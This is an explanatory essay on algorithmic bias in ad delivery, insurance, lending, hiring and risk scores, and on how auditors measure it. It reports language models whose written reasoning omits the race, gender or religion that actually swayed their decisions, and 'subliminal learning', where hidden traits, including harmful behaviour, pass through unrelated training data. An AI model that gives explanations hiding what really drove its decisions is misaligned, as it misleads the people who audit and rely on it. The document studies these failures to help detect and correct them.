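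The researchers ran Facebook advertisements for eleven kinds of job with the same target audience, timing and budget. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Housing advertisements reached audiences that were between 51% and 72% Black. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers used region as a proxy. They used public voter records to target white voters in some North Carolina media regions and Black voters in others, then worked out the racial split from Facebook's figures for each region.

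Part of the skew can come from prices. One advertisement's audience was more than 55% men on a very small budget and less than 45% men on a large one, which fits the idea that women cost more to reach. But the job advertisements all faced the same competition, so their content must have caused the differences between them. To test whether users' reactions were responsible, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but software could still process the image. Among advertisements targeted at all US adults, those with invisible pictures of stereotypically male interests had audiences of about 60% men, and those with invisible pictures of stereotypically female interests about 45%, much the same as the visible versions. Since users couldn't react to pictures they couldn't see, Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

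The experiment does not show which features the software used. Facebook asks users for their gender, so the software may have used it directly. For race, a proxy such as taste in music seems more likely. The researchers' advertisement for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while the audience for their hip-hop advertisement was 13% white. Few people would object to this for albums, but a model that learns from similar patterns can also affect who sees job and housing advertisements. Meta, Facebook's owner, later settled with the US government over how it delivered housing advertisements.

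### When a proxy is only a proxy

Nearly every feature correlates a little with some protected characteristic. Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and call almost any feature a proxy. Tschantz therefore distinguishes between whether a feature can stand in for a trait and whether a model uses that feature. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, also ask why the feature is useful.

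Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination by two conditions. A neutral practice must disproportionately harm a protected group, and it must be useful to the firm at least partly because it does so. A bank that avoids Black neighbourhoods in order to avoid Black customers meets the second condition on purpose. A firm with no such aim can also meet it if the protected trait helps predict what the firm wants to know and the permitted data do not capture that link more directly. They think that people rarely do this by accident but that AI systems will do it almost inevitably.

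Their example is a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Members are more likely to have these variants in the family. To test whether membership is a proxy for a trait, one can check whether it still predicts claims among people who are alike in that trait. Membership would probably no longer predict claims among people with the same genetic risk, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It would predict claims as well as before among people of the same race, so it is probably not a proxy for race, even if most of those who pay more are Black.

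The zone in the lending example fails this test completely. The officers approved 40% of group A and 60% of group B in each zone, so the zone predicts approval only through group membership. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) gives a similar example from car insurance, in which shopping at a men's clothing store predicts claims because it reveals gender.

Postcode is a harder case in car insurance, because traffic, theft and repair prices differ between places. Suppose average claims per driver are as follows.

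| Postcode (invented) | Group A | Group B | Share of drivers in group A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | $500 | 80% | $580 |
| 2 | $500 | $400 | 20% | $420 |

An insurer that prices by postcode alone charges $160 more in postcode 1. Drivers of the same group cost only $100 more there, which reflects the postcode's own link to claims. The other $60 arises because postcode 1 has a larger share of group A drivers, whose claims are higher in both places. The postcode therefore predicts claims in its own right and also serves as a proxy for group membership. The pricing counts as proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, which requires only that the postcode's usefulness derive "at least in part" from group membership.

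Whether the postcode acts as a proxy for group membership depends on what else the insurer knows. If group A's claims are higher only because its members drive further to work, a model that included mileage would attribute the $60 to mileage and still attribute $100 to the postcode. Group A would still pay more on average, but the postcode would no longer be a proxy, and the insurer would have to justify an ordinary disparate impact. If the insurer dropped the postcode and recorded nothing better, training would shift weight to other variables that correlated with it. Prince and Schwarcz expect this whenever a regulator bans only the obvious proxies.

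The test also depends on the recorded outcome being an accurate measure of the behavior of interest. Living in a heavily policed district predicts arrest even among people of the same race, so this trait would pass the test, although it may have no link to offending.

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, says that US law has no clear test for proxies. Fagan proposes comparing whole algorithms and preferring the one whose features have the weakest total proxy power. This suits models with many weak features better than banning particular features does, though Fagan concedes that choosing is harder when two algorithms give comparable but not identical results. In Europe and Canada, there is a separate dispute over whether a proxy can amount to direct discrimination.

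## Bias that language models do not state

Amazon trained its abandoned recruiting models on its own files. An employer can now paste a résumé into a *large language model*, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model usually has no data on that employer's past decisions, so any bias in its answer comes from the general text it was trained on or from what its developer did afterwards.

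Developers build these models in two main stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. It learns which words people tend to use together, including stereotypes about who commits crimes or runs companies. In the second stage, *alignment*, people typically compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Raters will choose the other answer over a racist statement, but a recommendation to reject an applicant may look reasonable to them because they don't see what the model would have recommended for the same person under another name. Alignment can therefore train a model to reject prejudice when someone asks about it, without removing the prejudice from its decisions. Researchers call a bias *overt* or *explicit* if it shows in what a model states about a group, and *covert*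 or *implicit* if it shows only in how the model treats people.

### Names on résumés

Most models released since 2024 lean slightly towards Black and female applicants, if they lean at all. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview. They used 6,006 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair differed only in having a distinctively Black or a distinctively white name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the white applicant in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so the gap in favour of white names was

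(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters. Of the 13 newer models, seven significantly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and the other six showed no statistically significant gap after correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no measurable gap for race or gender.

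Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in alignment caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after alignment. They also switched off reasoning in the models designed for it.

A small average gap can hide many decisions that changed with the applicant's name. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names. It gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, which means that only the Black applicant succeeded in about 2,180 pairs and only the white applicant in about 1,460. A Black applicant could thus lose an interview because of a name, even though the model favours Black names on average. Some of these differences may have little to do with race, since swapping one white name for another might also change the model's answer.

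Averages by race can hide bias when race and sex interact. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work history, education and skills at random from real distributions and assigned names at random. Compared with similar white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. The overall gap between Black and white applicants was only 0.07 points, because Black women's higher scores offset Black men's lower scores. If an employer hired everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants, a Black man's chance of being hired would be 1.4 percentage points lower than a similar white man's, and a Black woman's would be 1.7 points higher.

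The 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study added four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers' summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favoured women. It attributes the penalty for Black men to "most models" in one passage and to all five in another.

GPT-3.5 favoured women in An's study and men in Gao's. An's team asked the model to score a randomly composed résumé, whereas Gao's asked for a yes or no on matched pairs, and the two teams may have used different versions of the model. Neither study shows which of these differences explains the opposite results.

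The rest of the prompt can affect bias as much as the choice of model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used a simple task like those in earlier studies. They gave models real IT résumés under different names, with an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then kept the instruction and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same résumés. The gap for a smaller model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11.

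When the researchers asked the three commercial models to reason before answering, the gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gap, but the gap was about as large after they removed that language. Whenever the added details produced a bias, it favoured Black or female applicants, by up to 12 points. Some models also favoured applicants whose résumés had no name but listed an alumni network at a historically Black college, so deleting names does not reliably remove the bias.

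*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) tested résumé screening as a document search, in which three models picked out the résumés that best matched a job. According to Brookings, white-associated names did better in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. These percentages show how often one group came out ahead, but not by how much.

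### Dialect

Dialect is a less obvious sign of race than a distinctive name. For *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They paired about 2,000 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They also ran the test on unpaired tweets. Without mentioning race, they had each model complete a sentence about what a person who says this tends to be like, and compared how probable it made words such as "intelligent" and "lazy" for each dialect.

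The models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits than any that psychologists had recorded in surveys of Americans' views of Black people since 1933. They also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When sentencing a defendant for murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides cases on such evidence, so these figures show the direction of the bias better than its size in practice. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

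Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback, to see what alignment had changed. They rated the adjectives that each model linked to African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt used the dialect without naming the group, the average did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). The researchers point out that developers know about overt racism and filter it out, but common sets of feedback data contain no examples that would train a model to treat the two dialects equally.

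Training can work against African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that filters meant to clean up training text remove a disproportionate amount of the dialect, which makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections. It also cites evidence that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during alignment, are on average 4% less accurate on text in the dialect and often score it lower.

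*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) found stronger bias when a model compared tweets in the two dialects directly than when it judged each tweet alone, and stronger still when the prompt named the dialects. Extra training on matched examples reduced the gap for some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but did not consistently reduce it in direct comparisons.

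### Associations and decisions

A similar contrast between single judgements and comparisons appears in Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with groups. In their version, a model receives a list of words and writes one of two labels beside each. If the labels are Julia and Ben and the words concern weddings and offices, the score is

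bias = share of Julia's words about weddings + share of Ben's words about offices − 1

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means complete association. If a model assigns Julia six wedding words and two office words, and assigns Ben one wedding word and five office words, the score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1 = 0.58.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes and found bias on 19. In 98% of ambiguous cases on a standard test of explicit bias, GPT-4 had correctly answered that there was not enough information. But in one word test it wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones.

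The team then asked the models to write short profiles of two people and assign them to two roles. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a white candidate for an executive's. The bias was weaker when the researchers asked about one person at a time, probably because a model can then approve everyone. GPT-4 mostly answered yes when asked whether female students should study science, but when it had to send one of a man and a woman to science and the other to the humanities, it tended to send the man to science.

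GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions. With each extra point on the bias score, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its first answer could have influenced the second.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. The model's agreement with openly stated stereotypes about Black people fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in a word test, the share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. The words "black" and "white" name colours as well as people, and when the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model's figure was 38.5%.

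Sun and colleagues examined a smaller Llama 3 model and found that the aligned version represented the ambiguous words mainly as colours. They infer that it did not treat the question as one about race, so it did not apply what it had learned in alignment. When they changed the model's internal representation of the two words to be more about race, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Their explanation would account for how one model can reject a stereotype and still reproduce it. It also suggests that tests with the word "black" overstate prejudice against people, since part of the association may concern the colour. Bai's role assignments are less open to that objection because they describe people.

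### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | Models | Task | Whom the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | 12 versions, GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Judge a speaker from a short text | Speakers of standard English |
| Bai and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 | Assign two people to two roles | Mostly white people and men, for the better roles |
| *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias* | Three search models | Pick résumés that match a job | White names in most tests |
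| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5, later four more | Score one résumé from 0 to 100 | Women; white men over Black men |
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models of 2024 and 2025 | Accept or reject, with company details | Black and female applicants |
| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | Answer yes or no to one applicant | White and male names in the 2023 model; Black and female names, or neither, in most later ones |

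The studies probably disagree partly because they signal race in different ways. A distinctively Black name seems to be enough for an aligned model to treat race as relevant, and developers may have overcorrected for this cue. Dialect doesn't seem to have the same effect. The question matters too, because asking a model to choose between two people forces it to treat them differently. The age of the model explains some of the remaining disagreement, though An's study and Gao's report conflicting results on gender even for GPT-3.5.

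Results vary still more in other experiments. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o favoured Asian applicants when it scored résumés one by one. When it ranked them against each other, it placed Black applicants well ahead of Native American ones, with average ranks of 2.6 and 3.8. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same résumés with and without names. One Gemini model gave a weak résumé a lower score when it had a name, whether that name was Black, Hispanic or white. Comparing only Black and white names would miss this penalty. An employer can't infer from any of these studies how its own model will behave with its own prompt. A preference for minority applicants also carries legal risk, because discrimination law generally protects white and male applicants too.

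### Reasons missing from the reasoning

Many models can write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. An employer cannot rely on this text to check for bias, because the model need not mention everything that affected its decision. A model may need the written steps to solve a hard mathematical problem, but it can produce a plausible justification for either accepting or rejecting a résumé.

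Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they altered the applicant's race or gender. Neither factor appeared in its reasoning for any of the résumés.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that searches for unstated biases. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might sway a decision. The program then writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and counts how often the tested model's decision changes in each direction. It reports an unstated bias if the effect is statistically significant and the tested model cites the feature in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

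Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing debts that were too high for the applicant's income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

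Arcuschin and colleagues used the program to test seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Every unstated gender bias it found favoured women, and every racial or ethnic one favoured minorities. The effects in hiring were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than those Karvonen and Marks had found. The program also found preferences that earlier researchers had not looked for. Google's two Gemma 3 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved more loans when the application suggested good English, and the Gemma models also preferred a formal tone. Such preferences could disadvantage immigrants even if the model favours minority names.

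xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unstated biases, partly because it mentioned race and gender so often. It brought up one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Sometimes it dismissed the feature as irrelevant, which the program still counted as citing it. A model that mentions race more often is easier to check, but its decisions may be no fairer.

The program found 85% of the secret biases that the researchers had planted in a model as a test, but it can find only features that the first language model proposes. Rewriting an application can also change more than the intended feature, and the team discarded 42% of the proposed features for that reason. Reasoning doesn't reliably remove hidden bias. Karvonen and Marks saw the bias return under a stricter hiring instruction, and the title of a 2026 paper, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces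 Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describes the benefit as selective.

### A repair inside the model

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried changing how the model represents race and gender. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers called *activations*. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction that corresponds to race. They then moved every applicant to the midpoint along that direction:

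new activations = old activations − (position − midpoint) × direction

If Black applicants average 2 along this direction and white applicants average 6, the formula sets every applicant's value to 4 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

The repair usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point, and they always stayed below 2.5. It also reduced the bias caused by college names, although the researchers had identified the directions using unrelated, invented texts that signalled race more openly. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

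The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model cannot apply it. Karvonen and Marks tested it on only four open models, and only for bias between Black and white people and between men and women. Sun and colleagues reduced bias in the opposite way, by making a model represent race more strongly. Both results could hold if a model fails to account for race in an ambiguous word test but overcorrects for it when given a name. However, neither team tested the other's remedy on its own task.

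### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this can pass on a trait even when the data have no apparent connection with it. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that students named owls over 60% of the time, against about 12% in the comparison. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, describes the same effect with a teacher that behaved harmfully in many situations.

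Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model, the model before any special training. This suggests that the numbers carry traces of the teacher's weights that a different model cannot pick up. The mechanism is still unclear, and Nature Asia notes that the researchers mostly chose simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights. The paper acknowledges that OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models in which Cloud's team found the effect reliably.

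No model in these experiments passed on a racial or gender bias, so the danger to hiring or lending systems remains a conjecture. If such a bias can spread this way, inspecting the training data would not reveal it. An inspector can detect an ordinary proxy, such as a postcode, by checking how it correlates with group membership, but a list of numbers does not describe people, so there are no groups to compare. The inspector would have to find out which model produced the data and whether both models were built from the same base model, and then test the new model's decisions.

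## How bias is measured

An auditor can count a model's decisions even if they can learn nothing from its training data or weights. The result depends on which people they compare and what they hold constant, so two sound tests of the same model can give conflicting results.

### The four-fifths rule

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer's model screens 400 white and 100 Black applicants and picks 200 and 36 of them for interview. The selection rates are 50% and 36%, and the simplest measure of the disparity is their ratio:

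ratio = lower selection rate / highest selection rate = 36% / 50% = 0.72

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, and three other federal agencies set a threshold for this ratio in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the *four-fifths rule*, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80, but not a higher one, as evidence of *adverse impact*, the guidelines' name for a disparity that an employer has to justify (EEOC, 2024). This employer would have needed to invite four more Black applicants to reach the threshold.

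Under the guidelines, a smaller disparity can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people, or if special recruitment made the pool of candidates unusual. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how existing law on adverse impact may apply to selection tools that use AI. The agency has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", and Chien and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers still give it far more weight than it has in law.

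The ratio can look harmless when nearly everyone passes. Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs, and about 1.3% of tests on Black officers came back positive, compared with 0.3% for white officers. The pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99. Yet Black officers failed more than four times as often, and could lose their jobs for it. Because the rule compares pass rates, a large difference in failure rates barely changes the ratio.

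Measured bias also depends on the stage at which selection rates are compared. In *Connecticut v Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion to supervisor, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 22.9% of all Black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the favourable final result did not excuse the exam, because the law protects the individuals the exam excluded. The guidelines, by contrast, told agencies that they usually need not examine each stage if the whole process showed no adverse impact. Many hiring models do only the first round of screening, so an employer that checks only its final hires can miss a disparity the model caused. Selection rates also leave out people who never applied, for instance because Facebook's software did not show them the advertisement.

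The EEOC rescinded the guidelines on 8 December 2026, according to an Associated Press story in WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies to report demographic* (2026). At the same meeting, it ended the annual reports in which larger employers listed their workers by race and sex. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) describes the rescission as a final rule. The National Law Review had reported in the summer that the plan covered the guidelines' interpretive parts, would probably take effect in January 2027, and would not affect other agencies' use of them. Anyone can still calculate the ratio, and courts have never treated the four-fifths threshold as binding.

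### Ruling out chance

A ratio takes no account of how many people it describes. *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* calls the 80% line arbitrary and cites a critique that the legal scholar Elaine Shoben published in the year the agencies adopted it. Shoben wanted courts to use a statistical test instead. The usual one for two selection rates is the *two-proportion test*:

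z = difference between the rates / √[*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *r* is the selection rate for both groups together, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in each group. The denominator is the *standard error*, the typical size of a difference produced by chance alone. In the employer's case *r* is 236/500, or 0.472, and the standard error is 0.056, so the difference of 0.14 is about 2.5 standard errors. If the model did not tend to favour either group, a difference at least this large would arise about once in 80 samples.

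Statisticians conventionally call a result *significant* if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, which corresponds to a z above 1.96. The Supreme Court adopted a similar standard in *Castaneda v Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries in a Texas county where Mexican Americans made up 79% of the population but 39% of those summoned. The Court wrote that a social scientist would doubt that chance explained a difference of more than two or three standard deviations, and the difference in that county was about 29.

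Now suppose that the employer had a quarter as many applicants and invited 50 of 100 white applicants and 9 of 25 Black applicants. The ratio is still 0.72, but z falls to about 1.25, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in five. The disparity is no longer statistically significant, even though the model may be the same. A small employer can therefore use a biased model for years without a significant result in any single year. The ratio is also unstable in a sample this small, since one more invitation to a Black applicant would raise it to 0.80.

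Large samples cause the opposite problem, because they can make even small differences statistically significant. If a vendor's model screens 100,000 people from each group and selects 50% of one and 49% of the other, the ratio is 0.98 but z is about 4.5. Chien and colleagues write that courts generally want a disparity to be practically significant as well. However, when Black officers sued over the Boston hair test, a federal appeals court held in *Jones v City of Boston* (2014) that they could make their initial case on statistical significance alone.

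A significance test can be applied even to a model that always gives the same answer to the same application, because chance still affects who applies. The test treats this year's applicants as a sample of all the people the model might assess, so it can help an auditor predict how the model will treat future applicants.

### Groups inside groups

A model can give equal results by race and by sex and still disadvantage people according to the combination of the two.

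| Applicants (invented) | Number | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| White women | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Black men | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Black women | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The model selects half of the white applicants, half of the Black applicants, half of the men and half of the women. An auditor who compares selection rates by race and sex separately would find a ratio of 1.00 both times. But a Black woman is only two thirds as likely to be selected as a Black man, and a white man is only two thirds as likely to be selected as a white woman.

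Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this problem *fairness gerrymandering* in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* and gave a similar example. A court faced the same problem in *DeGraffenreid v General Motors* (1976), where five Black women challenged seniority-based layoffs. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs. The trial court rejected the sex discrimination claim because the company had employed white women before 1964. It also refused to let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in one claim. Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case in 1989 to introduce the term *intersectionality*. Other courts have since accepted combined claims.

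Auditors can test every combination of characteristics, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five yes-or-no characteristics already give 32 groups. If an auditor tests 100 groups that a model treats fairly, about five will look significantly different by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is, in general, as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution, though approximate searches worked on the real data they tried.

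The groups also become too small to test. With 25 people in each of two groups and selection rates near 50%, the gap must exceed about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant. With 1,000 in each, about 4.4 points is enough. Ferrara found that standard measures flagged small groups for differences that were mostly noise, while fixed thresholds missed real disparities in large groups. For large groups, Ferrara's alternative uses a test related to the z-test. For small ones, it uses a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior assumption. It also reports the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size. For some groups, an auditor can report only that the data are inconclusive.

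### Regression and the Apple Card

Employers and lenders often reply to a disparity by pointing out that the groups differ in some relevant way. *Regression* is the standard method for checking such a reply. It estimates how a decision varies with one factor while holding others, called *controls*, constant. A regression of credit limits might take this form:

credit limit = *a* + *b* × woman + *c* × income + *d* × credit score

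The variable "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, so *b* is the average difference between women and men with the same income and credit score. If *b* is close to zero, income and credit score account for the gap.

New York's financial regulator used this method to investigate the Apple Card, a credit card Apple launched with Goldman Sachs in August 2019. That November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder described a similar experience. Within days, the bank raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'.

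For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services ran regressions on the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no unlawful discrimination, whether by disparate treatment or disparate impact. The bank could explain each complainant's result by factors such as debt, income and missed payments. Spouses who complained had usually assumed that shared finances entitled them to equal terms, but the two spouses typically had different credit scores, and in some couples only one was named on the mortgage.

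This is good evidence that the bank did not treat women worse because of their sex. It is weaker evidence that the card's terms were fair, because the result depends on which factors the analysis controlled for. The regulator did not publish a full list of those factors or the size of any remaining gap. It also conceded that income, assets and credit history, which lenders may lawfully use, often reflect past racial and gender discrimination.

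An invented bank shows how a control can hide a disparity. Its male and female applicants are equally likely to repay, but 60% of the women and only 20% of the men have short credit histories, because many couples put their loans in the husband's name. The bank approves 80% of applicants with long histories and 40% of those with short ones, regardless of sex. It therefore approves

women: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%

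men: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%

The ratio is 0.78. If the auditor adds length of credit history as a control, the gap between women and men falls to zero, because the bank treats women and men with equally long histories the same. But applicants with short histories repay just as well in this example, so the bank has no good reason for the 16-point gap. The regression does not show whether credit history should count.

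American lawyers call a control *tainted* if discrimination may have shaped it. For example, a university accused of underpaying women might control for academic rank even though it had been slower to promote women. Leaving out a legitimate control is also a mistake, since it can make a fair employer look biased. The Supreme Court held in *Bazemore v Friday* (1986) that a regression can count as evidence without including every measurable factor, though omissions normally affect how much weight it deserves.

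In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2018), Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest a way to limit the choice of controls. The auditor first uses all the available information to estimate how likely each person is to repay, then controls for that estimate alone. In the invented bank, every applicant would have the same estimate, so the 16-point gap would reappear. The method fails if the record of who repaid is biased. Ferrara's related test for rankings removes whatever the permitted features explain from both the ranking and the protected characteristic, then checks for any remaining association between the two, including curved relationships that a simple regression would miss. The auditor still has to decide which features to permit.

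### Changing one detail

A *paired test* avoids controls by comparing two applications that are identical except for one detail. Collier ran one at St George's when he asked Evans to enter the same applicant twice. Researchers have long sent employers pairs of invented résumés, and several of the language-model studies above tested software in the same way. The auditor doesn't need to know any real applicant's race.

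Pairs in which both applications succeed or both fail reveal no difference in treatment, so the usual significance test uses only the others. In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. If the name made no difference, each kind of split would be about equally common. The test gives

z = (953 − 443) / √(953 + 443) ≈ 13.7

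This somewhat overstates the certainty, because four pairs shared each job advert, but chance is not a plausible explanation.

The test finds no difference if the model never uses the altered detail. The lender described earlier, whose model uses only an applicant's zone, approves 10% of group A and 90% of group B. Suppose an auditor submits one application twice with the same address, marked once as group A and once as group B. The model gives the same answer both times, so the auditor would measure a gap of zero even after repeating the test for every applicant.

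To expose the proxy, the auditor would have to change the zone along with the group. But race may also be associated with a person's school, dialect, job history and income, so it is hard to know where to stop. If the auditor leaves these alone, the test misses any bias that works through them. Changing them all means the two applicants no longer have the same qualifications, and the employer can reply that it had good reasons to treat them differently. Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes a deeper objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, arguing that race is not a separate trait that one can switch while everything else about a person stays the same. This is a serious objection to treating a paired test as a complete measure of discrimination, but if a name changes a model's answer, that still needs explaining.

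Test applications can also be too strong or too weak to reveal bias. If an auditor at St George's had seen only who got an interview, pairs of outstanding or very weak candidates would have appeared to be treated equally, because the penalty would not have changed the decision. An auditor who sees decisions but not scores therefore needs pairs near the cut-off.

### The COMPAS dispute

The tests so far measure who gets a favourable decision, while others measure how often a model is wrong about each group. These error measures became famous through COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Courts use the scores in bail and sentencing decisions, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider them, with warnings, in *State v Loomis* (2016).

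Angwin, Larson and colleagues examined the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, for ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016). They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years.

| Broward County defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
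| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, or 45%, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. It had failed to flag 48% of the white defendants who reoffended, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

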